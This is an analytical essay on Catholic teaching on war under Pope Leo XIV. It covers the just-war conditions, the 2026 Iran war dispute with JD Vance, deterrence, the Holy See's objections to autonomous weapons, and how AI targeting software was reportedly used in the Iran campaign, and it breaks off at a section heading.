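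The spending figure shows that governments are arming, but not that they are wrong to do so. Many European countries raised their budgets because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Leo writes that leaders present the increases as a response to external threats, but he does not discuss whether the threats are real. In *Presentation of the Message for the World Day of Peace 2026*, Cardinal Michael Czerny (2025), who heads the department for human development, told reporters that the message goes "much deeper than policy or strategy", that peace is not a utopian dream, and that its place is first of all in the human heart. Czerny describes the text accurately, but it gives a defence minister no way to judge how much air defence is too much.

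### The just-war conditions

The just-war tradition goes back to Augustine in the fifth century, and Thomas Aquinas gave it its classic form in the thirteenth. The current official version is in the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the summary of doctrine that John Paul II approved. A government may defend its country by force once all peace efforts have failed, as long as no international authority has the power to protect it. Four conditions must hold at the same time:

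- The damage that the aggressor inflicts is lasting, grave and certain.
- All other means of ending it have proved impractical or ineffective.
- The defence has serious prospects of success.
- The use of arms will not produce worse evils than the one it is meant to remove.

The destructive power of modern weapons weighs "very heavily" in judging the fourth condition. The decision belongs to those responsible for the common good, in practice governments.

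Two further rules govern the fighting itself, and a country with every right to defend itself still fights unjustly if it breaks them. Discrimination means attacking only combatants and military targets. The Catechism accordingly condemns the indiscriminate destruction of cities and requires humane treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The fourth condition applies a similar test to the whole war, but commanders must apply this one to each attack.

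Catholic teaching became more reluctant about war during the twentieth century. The Second Vatican Council asked for an evaluation of war "with an entirely new attitude", and *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace* (Winright, 2024) traces a movement towards nonviolence from the council onwards. The teaching is not always consistent. Catholic Moral Theology's *The Promotion of Peace* notes that the Church's 2004 compendium of social teaching calls war "never an appropriate way" to resolve problems between nations, but soon afterwards explains when military force is permissible.

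Francis went further in his 2020 encyclical, *Fratelli tutti* (Francis, 2022, audiobook edition). In section 258 he observes that governments have "justified" every recent war, and that a broad reading of legitimate defence lets them excuse even preventive attacks. He adds that the power of modern weapons over civilians may have become uncontrollable. He concludes that war's risks will "probably always be greater than its supposed benefits", so it is "very difficult nowadays" to invoke the old criteria. In effect, he thinks hardly any war can now pass the fourth condition. But he does not abolish the conditions, and the words "probably" and "very difficult" leave a small possibility that a war could still meet them.

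In a blunter footnote to the section, Francis writes that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's idea of a just war. First Things' *Just War and Fratelli Tutti* objects that he never develops this. The complaint is fair to the footnote, but the main text does give a reason. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Francis told Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, that one can no longer speak of a just war, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Catholic Church removes ‘just’ from the theory of war*. The theologian Joseph Capizzi argues in *Just War and Judgment in Fratelli Tutti* (2024) that popes who treat "war" only as a failure have struggled to speak clearly about the invasion, because the word covers both the aggressor's violence and the victim's resistance.

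### The quarrel over the Iran war

The theory became an issue in American politics after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, warned that the American rationale for preemptive strikes could set the whole world ablaze. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington said the war was neither "morally legitimate" nor "just" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Pope Leo and President Trump* (Zambrana Tévar, 2026) recounts that in April Leo called Trump's threat to destroy "a whole civilization" truly unacceptable, and that Trump called Leo "WEAK on Crime" and "terrible for Foreign Policy".

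Vice President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, objected on theological grounds after Leo said that God never sides with "those who yesterday wielded the sword and today launch bombs". At the University of Georgia on 14 April, Vance replied that there was "more than a 1,000-year tradition of just war theory", according to the National Catholic Reporter. He asked whether God had not been on the side of the American soldiers who liberated France from the Nazis, according to To Vima, and told the Pope to be careful about theology. House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*.

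Bishop James Massa, who chairs the American bishops' committee on doctrine, responded the next day without naming Vance. In the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Chairman on Doctrine Issues Clarification on Just War Theory*, he said that Leo was speaking from within the just war tradition, which allows a nation to go to war only in self-defence, once peace efforts have failed. In support, he quoted Leo's statement that God does not hear the prayers of "those who wage war", which Massa took to mean those who attack, not those who resist them.

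That interpretation works for the sentence Massa chose, but less well for the one that had provoked Vance. The soldiers who liberated France did launch bombs, and Leo's words, taken literally, condemn them. Vance had found a real overstatement, but it did little to justify the war he was defending. Liberating an occupied country defends a victim, which the tradition has always allowed. To justify attacking Iran, he would have had to show that Iran was inflicting lasting, grave and certain damage and that nothing short of war could stop it. Massa also oversimplified the history. Aquinas allowed rulers to make war to punish a wrong, and popes and bishops narrowed just cause to defence mainly in the twentieth century.

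Leo said on 18 April that he had "no intention of getting into a debate," according to USCCB's *Pope condemns killings in Iran, speaks on migration, same-sex blessings*.

### Whether legitimate defence still stands

Five weeks later Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, in which he calls just-war theory "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. The same sentence, in section 192, begins by preserving "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Some commentators concluded that he had repudiated the theory, and one Protestant ethicist asked whether he had made Catholics pacifist.

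Winright, a Catholic moral theologian who once worked in law enforcement, answers no. He notes that Leo still uses the theory's criteria in the encyclical. Leo insists that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants, calls armed force a last resort, and invokes proportionality in responding to aggression. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told Katolsk.no (2026) that, as he understands it, the outdated idea is a legitimate "war of choice". Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an ally of Leo's, told Reuters (carried by The Express Tribune, 2026) that the Pope was concerned with how world leaders had used the theory to justify going to war.

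Misuse alone would be a weak reason for Leo to call just war theory outdated, since the usual remedy for a misused rule is to apply it more strictly. Winright cites the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's remark that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* adds that Leo cites only *Fratelli tutti* as authority for calling the theory outdated, and that Francis offers no meaningful explanation there either.

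Leo gave a second reason on 6 June, when journalists on his flight to Madrid asked about Vance's defence of the Iran war. He said that the theory dates from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons. In the same exchange he said of Iran, "There is no just war there" (Giangrave, 2026, *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*). *‘Criteria for a just war not present’ in US-Israel war on Iran* (Dawn, 2026) reports him saying that the criteria for a just war were not present. He applied the theory while questioning it, which makes sense if he thinks the criteria can still condemn a war but should seldom reassure anyone who wants to start one.

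His remarks on Ukraine are also consistent with a right to self-defence. On 9 December 2025, after meeting President Zelensky, he said that Europe must be part of Ukraine's security guarantees. Magister observes that such guarantees largely involve weapons and armies. A month later Leo told diplomats that Ukraine's suffering followed from the use of force to violate others' borders. He has also kept condemning war in general terms, without withdrawing an invaded country's right to resist. In May 2026 he said that war "does not build security", according to Reuters' *Pope Leo decries 'sharp intensification' of war in Ukraine* (2026), and in June he told Spain's parliament that every war is a defeat of the capacity to negotiate, as McLellan (2026) reported.

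Legitimate defence is still allowed, but Leo has not said which conditions make up its "strictest sense". Winright assumes they are the Catechism's four. If so, just war theory survives under another name. He thinks an old word, "pacificist", best describes the Church's position. A pacificist believes humanity can abolish war, or nearly so, but accepts limited force to protect the innocent in the meantime.

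### An invaded country that receives an offer of weapons

Suppose a large country has invaded a smaller neighbour, occupied a fifth of its territory and begun bombing its cities. Two rounds of talks have failed because the invader insists on keeping the occupied provinces. Allies offer the smaller country air-defence missiles, artillery and long-range missiles. Its government can test the offer against each condition, and a Catholic committed to nonviolence can respond each time.

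| Condition | Just-war reading | Nonviolent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, grave and certain damage | Occupation and bombing meet it | Agrees |
| No other workable means | The failed talks count, but the government must stay open to new ones | Strikes, non-cooperation, sanctions and mediation need a serious trial first |
| Serious prospects of success | The weapons may create prospects that were missing | The weapons may only prolong a stalemate |
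| No worse evils than the one removed | The government must weigh deaths and escalation against life under occupation | Modern war almost never passes |
| Discrimination and proportionality in fighting | Air defence raises few problems; long-range missiles need strict limits on targets | Armies under pressure rarely keep such limits |

Under the third condition, a defence with no realistic chance of success is unjust. A large enough weapons delivery can create that chance, so the allies' decision partly determines whether the government may fight on. The chance of success also depends on the goal. Keeping the remaining four-fifths free may be realistic when retaking every province is not. If the government enlarges its aims as the weapons arrive, it has to judge the third and fourth conditions again.

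The two readings differ most on the second and fourth conditions. The second depends partly on evidence. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. This seriously challenges the assumption that only force works. However, many of those campaigns opposed a country's own rulers, who depend on its workers, officials and police. An invader who wants the land and doesn't need the people is less vulnerable to a strike, and nonviolence had little or no advantage in the study's cases of foreign occupation.

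A just-war thinker judges case by case whether a war meets the fourth condition, while an advocate of nonviolence tends to regard the question as settled. David Carroll Cochran's *The Catholic Case Against War* (University of Notre Dame Press) draws on Francis to argue the second view, stressing that modern warfare makes the criteria very hard ever to satisfy. An absolute pacifist would refuse to take up arms even if a war met every condition, because Jesus told Peter to put away his sword.

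Francis, who had come closer than any other pope to declaring every modern war unjust, did not apply his own words so strictly. In September 2022, two years after *Fratelli tutti*, a journalist asked him about sending arms to Ukraine. He said it could be morally acceptable as help for self-defence, but immoral if the supplier wanted to provoke more war or to sell weapons.

### Deterrence and the danger of disarming alone

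The Italian political theorist Flavio Felice, whom Diakonos quotes, argues that martyrdom is a decision of conscience whose consequences fall on the person who makes it, so "one cannot choose the martyrdom of others". In his view, a bystander who refuses in the name of peace to help a brother under attack condemns him to defeat, and the peace that follows is one in which the victims are dead and their killer is in charge. The editor of *Il Regno*, a progressive Catholic magazine, says that defence can be a grave duty for those responsible for other people's lives, and recalls how opportunism and fear helped the aggressors of the 1930s.

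Felice's argument against absolute pacifism is persuasive and consistent with the Catechism, which praises those who renounce violence provided they do not harm the rights and obligations of others. Leo has not asked governments to choose martyrdom for their citizens, though on St Stephen's Day in 2025 he complained that people who take the unarmed path of Jesus are often accused of favouring the enemy. But Felice also claims that a disarming peace can arise from deterrence. He and Leo disagree on this, because an unarmed peace by definition does not rest on threats.

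History partly supports Felice. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1986 that nuclear weapons had helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other, despite a rivalry that in earlier centuries would probably have ended in war. The usual reply is that the world was lucky. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. Eighty years without nuclear war are also weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk were 1% a year, which nobody would knowingly accept, the chance of getting through eighty years would be about 45%. No one knows the true risk, and removing the weapons could make conventional wars between great powers more likely.

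Ukraine is the hardest case for anyone who recommends trust. It gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for Russia's promise, in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, to respect its borders. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably keep Russia out. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer's argument is incomplete, because Moscow had controlled the launch of those weapons and Ukraine might not have been able to use them. Defenders of *Pacem in terris* can add that John XXIII wanted all sides to disarm together under inspection, but Russia kept thousands of warheads when Ukraine gave up its own.

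Whether restraint helps prevent war depends largely on why the adversary is arming. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished in 1976 between rivals who arm because they are afraid and rivals who want conquest. Frightened rivals can end up in a war that neither wants, as many historians think Europe's powers did in 1914, and restraint by one may calm the other. Restraint toward a rival who wants conquest, as in the 1930s, makes attack easier. Leo's reasoning about fear and trust fits the first situation well. For the second, Catholic teaching relies on legitimate defence, but a country cannot build an air force after the invasion has begun. A right to self-defence therefore implies some right to prepare, but Leo has not said how much.

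## Why does the Holy See object to machines deciding over life and death?

Leo accepts that an attacked country may defend itself, but not that it may let a machine decide whom to kill. The Holy See gives four reasons: a machine cannot make a moral judgement, leaders avoid responsibility by handing over the decision, killing by calculation reduces the victim to data, and cheap force used from a distance makes war more likely. All four apply to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They also apply in part to decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human to approve.

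The Holy See's objection is much older than Leo's papacy. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi* (2013), Tomasi told a UN meeting in Geneva that autonomous weapons and drones, "although distinct", raise much the same humanitarian problems. His main worry was that preprogrammed machines cannot make moral judgements about life and death.

### What each text adds

Before Leo's election, the Holy See (2025) explained its objection most fully in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial intelligence approved by Francis and written by the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education. The dicasteries grant that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and security. But they argue that autonomous weapons make war "more viable", which undermines the rule that force must be a last resort, and that these weapons could set off an arms race. They take seriously some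 researchers' fear that such weapons could threaten humanity's survival, but think people who misuse AI are the more pressing problem.

In the 2026 peace message, Leo XIV wrote that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as machines take over decisions about life and death. He put the word "delegated" in quotation marks, presumably because he thinks nobody can pass such a decision to a machine. In the plenary address, he cited the same passage but blamed technological advances without mentioning the leaders. A listener could conclude that technology alone shifts these decisions to machines, a kind of fatalism that Leo had warned against in the peace message.

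Leo made this objection a moral rule in *Magnifica humanitas*. Section 198 of the encyclical describes moral judgement as a matter of conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person", so nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The American bishops' guide, USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), lists three requirements from section 200: a clear chain of responsibility that leads to a human being, human control over lethal force, and an international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. The control must be "effective, self-aware and responsible", according to a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), and leaders may not hand the decision to "opaque or automated processes".

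Leo also wants to "disarm" AI, which means more than banning weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) explains the word as freeing AI from the logic of armed competition and returning it to human purposes. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in conflict areas of Nigeria, takes "disarm" literally when it applies to weapons.

On 30 October 2026, four weeks before the plenary, Leo told a Vatican meeting on the future of AI that a person on a target list or in a border-control database risks becoming a mere data point, according to Constantin (2026), in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people whom the systems harmed would then face a "faceless entity" instead of a responsible human. The theme of his next peace message, for 1 January 2027, was announced in August and begins "Disarming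 Technology", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2027* (2026).

### Ban, moratorium or human control

The Holy See's diplomats ask for more specific measures than the popes usually do. In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho called for an immediate moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating body in Geneva, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). In November the Holy See submitted a working paper to the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their conference ended a few days before the plenary began.

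| Text | What the Holy See asks for |
|---|---|
| *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | Reconsider development and prohibit use, starting with more human control |
| The 2026 peace message, December 2025 | No specific measure on AI weapons |
| Pacho's statement, February 2026 | Immediate moratorium on development and use; human control |
| *Magnifica humanitas*, May 2026 | Human control, clear responsibility, a shared international framework |
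| Leo's address of 30 October 2026 | Progress towards a ban; international bodies with real oversight |
| Working paper, November 2026 | Moratorium now, then a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest |
| The plenary address, 26 November 2026 | No specific measure |

These demands are compatible. A moratorium would halt the weapons while governments negotiate, a treaty would make the limits permanent, and human control is the standard that any permitted weapon would have to meet. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, had already made all three demands in Geneva and asked negotiators to define "appropriate control" and "human judgement" more clearly.

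Which weapons the Holy See wants banned is less clear. The November paper would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Holy See Mission to the UN in New York has also welcomed the Secretary-General's narrower proposal to ban weapons that work "without human control or supervision". That proposal would seem to leave supervised weapons legal even if they target people.

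Armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision, according to the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026). A system that shoots down incoming missiles could stay legal under the November paper. A missile that selects a warship by itself is harder to classify, because it targets the ship but would predictably kill the sailors aboard. Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines seems to cover such a missile, but the November paper's wording might not. Navies would also resist a ban on these missiles much more than a ban on robots that hunt infantry.

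### Whether a machine can judge

Balestrero took his main argument from Francis, who distinguished choices from decisions. A navigation program can choose the fastest of three routes, but only the driver can decide that visiting a sick relative is worth the trip. For Francis, making an ethical decision means considering values and duties as well as outcomes.

The laws of war often require judgment. If a weapon detects a rocket launcher next to a house where a family is sheltering, proportionality requires someone to weigh the family's lives against the military gain, and there is no formula for comparing the two. Catholic Review quotes an earlier Holy See statement that applying these laws takes "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment". In the November paper, as summarised in InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See holds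 that proportionality and the distinction between fighters and civilians call for virtues that only humans have. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, likewise objects that a machine has no conscience and no understanding of human dignity.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can wait for a clearer view before it fires. It does not want revenge, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

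Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the targeting system and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against coded prohibitions, such as a rule against firing on hospitals, and blocks any attack that would break one. If the attack passes, the program estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or aiming point that would reduce it. Arkin did not claim that anyone had built a robot good enough to send into battle, and he has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that one works.

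Arkin compares autonomous weapons with a frightened soldier at close range. But an operator watching the same sensor data from a safe distance isn't frightened either, and the governor could also block a human's illegal shot. His argument therefore supports letting machines block an attack more than it supports letting them start one. His case for autonomous weapons is stronger when the enemy jams communications or attacks too fast for people to follow, because there may then be no other defence.

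The Holy See would object even if Arkin's robots performed well. The two dicasteries write in a footnote to *Antiqua et nova* that even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature", meaning it would produce the results of thought without being a mind. Many philosophers reject this because they think a system that does everything a mind does is a mind.

Another version of the argument does not depend on that dispute. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagined a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates, but breaks no rule while doing it. Most of us think there is something wrong with sending him, even if he shoots the same people as a soldier with better motives would. So killing someone may require acting for the right reasons as well as choosing the right target, and a machine has no reasons of its own.

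Leo's position makes most sense as a complaint about the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and so starts a killing without judging whether those particular people should die. Leo insists that machines are tools and not persons, so it is odd for him to say that they decide anything. If the weapon is a tool, the commander has made the decision. Nobody objects to bullets because they have no reasons, since we look at the reasons of the person who fires.

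### Who answers for the death

Pacho said in February that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, "the burden of responsibility" disappears along with moral judgement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". The programmers can say they warned that the system might make mistakes, the commander can say that nobody could have predicted the one it made, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly be blamed when it kills civilians.

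Military lawyers reply that the commander remains responsible. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that an officer is responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon, just as for deploying any other weapon. Releasing an unpredictable machine in a crowded town is reckless in itself, so the officer cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer should formally accept the blame in advance.

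Leo's texts fit this reply better than they fit Sparrow's argument, because a leader can shirk only a responsibility he still has. Leo also asks in the encyclical for responsibility to be "clearly defined at every stage", from designers to users, which would be pointless if nobody could fairly bear it.

Owuamanam has a better answer to the lawyers. He accepts that a human may authorise the deployment, but objects that when the machine kills, nobody "holds that death in conscience". A court can punish an officer who accepted the blame in advance, even if the officer never thought about the people who died. This is a real loss, but AI did not create it, since artillery crews have seldom known whom their shells would hit.

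AI may still make it easier to evade responsibility. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) describes action in AI-driven warfare as distributed between humans and machines. When many engineers, contractors and officers are involved, each can blame the others. A law could limit this by requiring every deployment to have one named responsible officer and a record of what that officer knew. The argument from responsibility is therefore a good reason for strict rules, but a weaker one for a ban.

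### Death by calculation

The objection from dignity concerns how the victim dies. A machine that kills a man because he matches a profile has not recognised him as a person. In *Magnifica humanitas* Leo warns that AI turns defence into "threat prediction" and so reduces victims to data. Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, raised the same concern in 2013 when he asked governments for a moratorium on autonomous weapons.

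The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that killing people with older weapons is no more respectful. Soldiers firing a shell from twenty kilometres away do not recognise the people it hits, and a quick death from a robot may be less cruel than burning or starving in a siege. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, has warned fellow campaigners against relying too heavily on dignity, because people use the word to mean many different things.

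An incident George Orwell described from the Spanish Civil War helps to explain the objection. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The laws of war allowed the shot, and a machine that applied them perfectly would probably have fired. *Antiqua et nova* quotes a warning against letting algorithms exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". It applies the warning to governments that score their citizens' behaviour, but the warning also fits Orwell's case.

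However, mercy is unreliable. A soldier who spares one man may murder prisoners the next day. Engineers could also program a robot to spare anyone who is running away. The robot would be following a rule, not showing mercy, but the man with the trousers would still live and might not care why.

People can also kill someone for matching a profile without using an autonomous weapon. In its "signature strikes" in Pakistan, the United States attacked unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern, and humans approved the attacks. The dignity objection applies to those strikes too. It has less force against a weapon that finds its own way to a commander whom a human has identified and considered. The main problem, then, is killing strangers because they fit a category, whether a person or a program matches them to it.

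### Safer force and more frequent war

Religion News Service points out that Leo discusses AI in connection with both halves of just-war theory, the decision to go to war and the conduct of the fighting. He warns that a technology which allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" makes it morally easier to start a conflict. A government that expects none of its own soldiers to die has less to explain to its voters. Owuamanam adds that only the side with the machines loses this restraint, while the people most likely to face them cannot build or counter them.

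Strawser defended remote weapons in 2010 because he thought commanders should not expose their soldiers to risks that achieve nothing. This is hard to deny, and the opposite view would also count against body armour. Making war easier can help victims as well as aggressors, so whether it makes things worse depends partly on which side it helps. A small country that has lost many soldiers, for example, may be able to hold its border only with machines.

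The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns drones, which humans fly remotely. In wargames with military officers and other security professionals, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to send a drone than a piloted aircraft, but retaliated less when the enemy shot it down. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a strike that he expected to kill about 150 people, saying it would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Unmanned systems may therefore cause more small clashes but also help keep them from escalating.

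Autonomous systems could remove that second effect by leaving no time to reconsider. The Holy See warned in November that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". In a wargame that the American research institute RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame is limited evidence about a real crisis. But this danger is specific to machines that act on their own, and human control would directly reduce it.

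### If the weapon never made a mistake

Suppose engineers built a weapon that attacked only lawful targets and never caused excessive harm to civilians. The warnings about errors and unpredictability would not apply to it, and neither would Owuamanam's comparison with poison, which he says governments banned because nobody who uses it can predict or limit whom it kills. The argument from responsibility would lose most of its practical importance because there would be no wrongful deaths to answer for, although Catholics could still want a person to answer for the lawful ones.

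The objections from dignity and from the lack of moral reasons would still apply to a perfect weapon, because neither depends on the machine hitting the wrong person. But if the weapon saved civilians whom human soldiers would have killed by mistake, those civilians would die under a ban. Someone who accepts this has to believe that certain rules hold whatever the consequences. O'Connell describes such a view in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, in which the law rests on moral principles that governments may not reinterpret to keep up with new weapons.

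Catholic teaching absolutely prohibits some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, but it permits some killing in legitimate defence. The Church therefore has to explain why a permissible killing becomes impermissible when a machine selects the target. Leo answers that the person who kills must recognise the other as a person. He has not explained how a gunner who never sees his victims meets that requirement.

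A weapon that never killed civilians by mistake would strengthen the argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. Fear of killing civilians now makes some governments hesitate to go to war, and such a weapon would remove that fear along with the risk to their own troops. It would spare civilians even in an unjust war, but Leo writes in *Magnifica humanitas* that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

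### When a human approves the target

The Holy See's moral arguments cover more systems than the treaty it wants. *Antiqua et nova* defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify and strike targets "without direct human intervention". A program that gives an officer a list of names and waits for approval falls outside that definition, and the November ban would probably not cover it, even though Leo used a target list as his example in October.

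Including a human in the process can answer the objection about moral judgement only if that person actually judges. An officer who receives a hundred targets an hour from the software has 36 seconds for each. People under time pressure tend to accept what a computer recommends, especially when it has usually been right. To make a real decision, the officer needs time, some evidence besides the software's score, and the freedom to refuse. The demand in *Magnifica humanitas* for "self-aware" control and the ban on "opaque" processes would rule out approval by an officer who merely clicks a button.

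Responsibility is easier to assign here than with an autonomous weapon, perhaps too easy. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The officer with 36 seconds is in that position, while those who set the pace and bought the software are less exposed to blame. Leo's chain of responsibility from designer to user is a sensible remedy.

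The dignity objection applies almost unchanged to software that lists targets for an officer to approve, since the person on the list is already a data point before the officer reads the name. The argument about easier wars applies in part. Approving targets from an office keeps the victims out of sight, and finding targets faster lets an army continue bombing after it would otherwise have run out of them. But the same software could also help a tired analyst notice that a building on the list is now a school. The Holy See therefore has good reason to demand real human control over such software, but much less reason to demand a ban.

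### Positions in other religions

Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith statement in 2023 that called for "urgent united action against killer robots", according to Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign against these weapons. The statement shows that opposition extends beyond Catholics. The groups do not speak for all Muslims or Buddhists, however, since neither religion has an authority comparable to the pope.

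Other Christians have been more open to military AI. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI that many evangelical leaders signed. Much like Leo, they denied that anyone can delegate moral culpability in war to AI. But they thought AI might reduce the loss of life and protect civilians better, and they asked for it to be governed by just-war principles rather than banned.

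Owuamanam looks for support in African thought, including Ubuntu and the Igbo principle of Igwebuike. In the relational traditions he works within, a person comes to exist through relationships with others. He would ask whether any weapon or database can account for those relationships or can only process the person as a unit. People who do not share the Christian belief that God made humans in his image could object to a target list on these relational grounds.

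## How do armies use AI now, and what rules apply?

Leo told the plenary that machines increasingly make decisions about life and death. The 2026 war on Iran, the best-documented recent case, supports part of that claim. American commanders used software to find and rank targets, choose weapons and draft plans of attack, much faster than staff officers could have done alone. But nobody has published evidence that a machine gave the final order for a strike. Five days before the address, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing rules for weapons that can strike without a final human order. Those rules would probably not cover most of the software the Americans used in Iran.

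### From sensor data to strike

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!

Maven now does far more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggested which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with what munitions. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems, but Maven let them go from identifying a target to attacking it on a single screen.

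In outline, software and people divide the work like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sorts images, signals and reports | Decide where to look |
| Identification | Marks likely military objects, and the schools and hospitals it has on record | Check what a site is and record it |
| Nomination | Lists targets by type and ranks them | Set the criteria and drop unsuitable targets |
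| Review | Compares old and new images if someone asks | Confirm that the target is military and lawful |
| Planning | Recommends a unit, a route and a weapon | Choose a plan |
| Approval | Displays the recommendation | Order the strike or refuse it |
| Assessment | Processes damage reports and produces a new list | Judge the result |

An officer formally approves a strike near the end of the process. By then, the software may already have determined which sites the officer considers, in what order and with what evidence. The officer is therefore in control only if somebody has checked the earlier steps.

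AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, according to former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). For fixed sites, they said, American analysts have compiled lists over decades, which military lawyers scrutinize. Reviewers look at these sites again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Accounts differ more on the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir and the military connected it to Maven in late 2024. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that it helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A model that summarises a file has much less influence over who dies than one that proposes the target. Outsiders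 cannot tell which account is most accurate without the system's records.

### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours of opening the war on 28 February 2026.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. If 20 teams worked round the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. The number of teams is an assumption, since the Pentagon has not said how many it had. If the teams rejected one in five targets, they would have had to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which would leave about 23 minutes for each.

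The pace later slowed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, the same 20 teams would have had well over an hour for each target.

The arithmetic shows that a large staff could have reviewed every target, but not that it did. It also leaves out the work done before the war. If most of the first day's targets came from old lists, analysts may have spent days on some of them. The average also hides differences between targets, because a radar station in the desert needs less checking than a building in a town. Half an hour of review gives little protection if the reviewer sees only the information that produced the recommendation.

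It would be more useful to know how often reviewers rejected targets. If they approved nearly all of them, either the target lists were excellent or the review was a formality, and an independent check of a sample of targets could show which. The Pentagon has not published a rejection rate or such a check for the Iran campaign.

### The school at Minab

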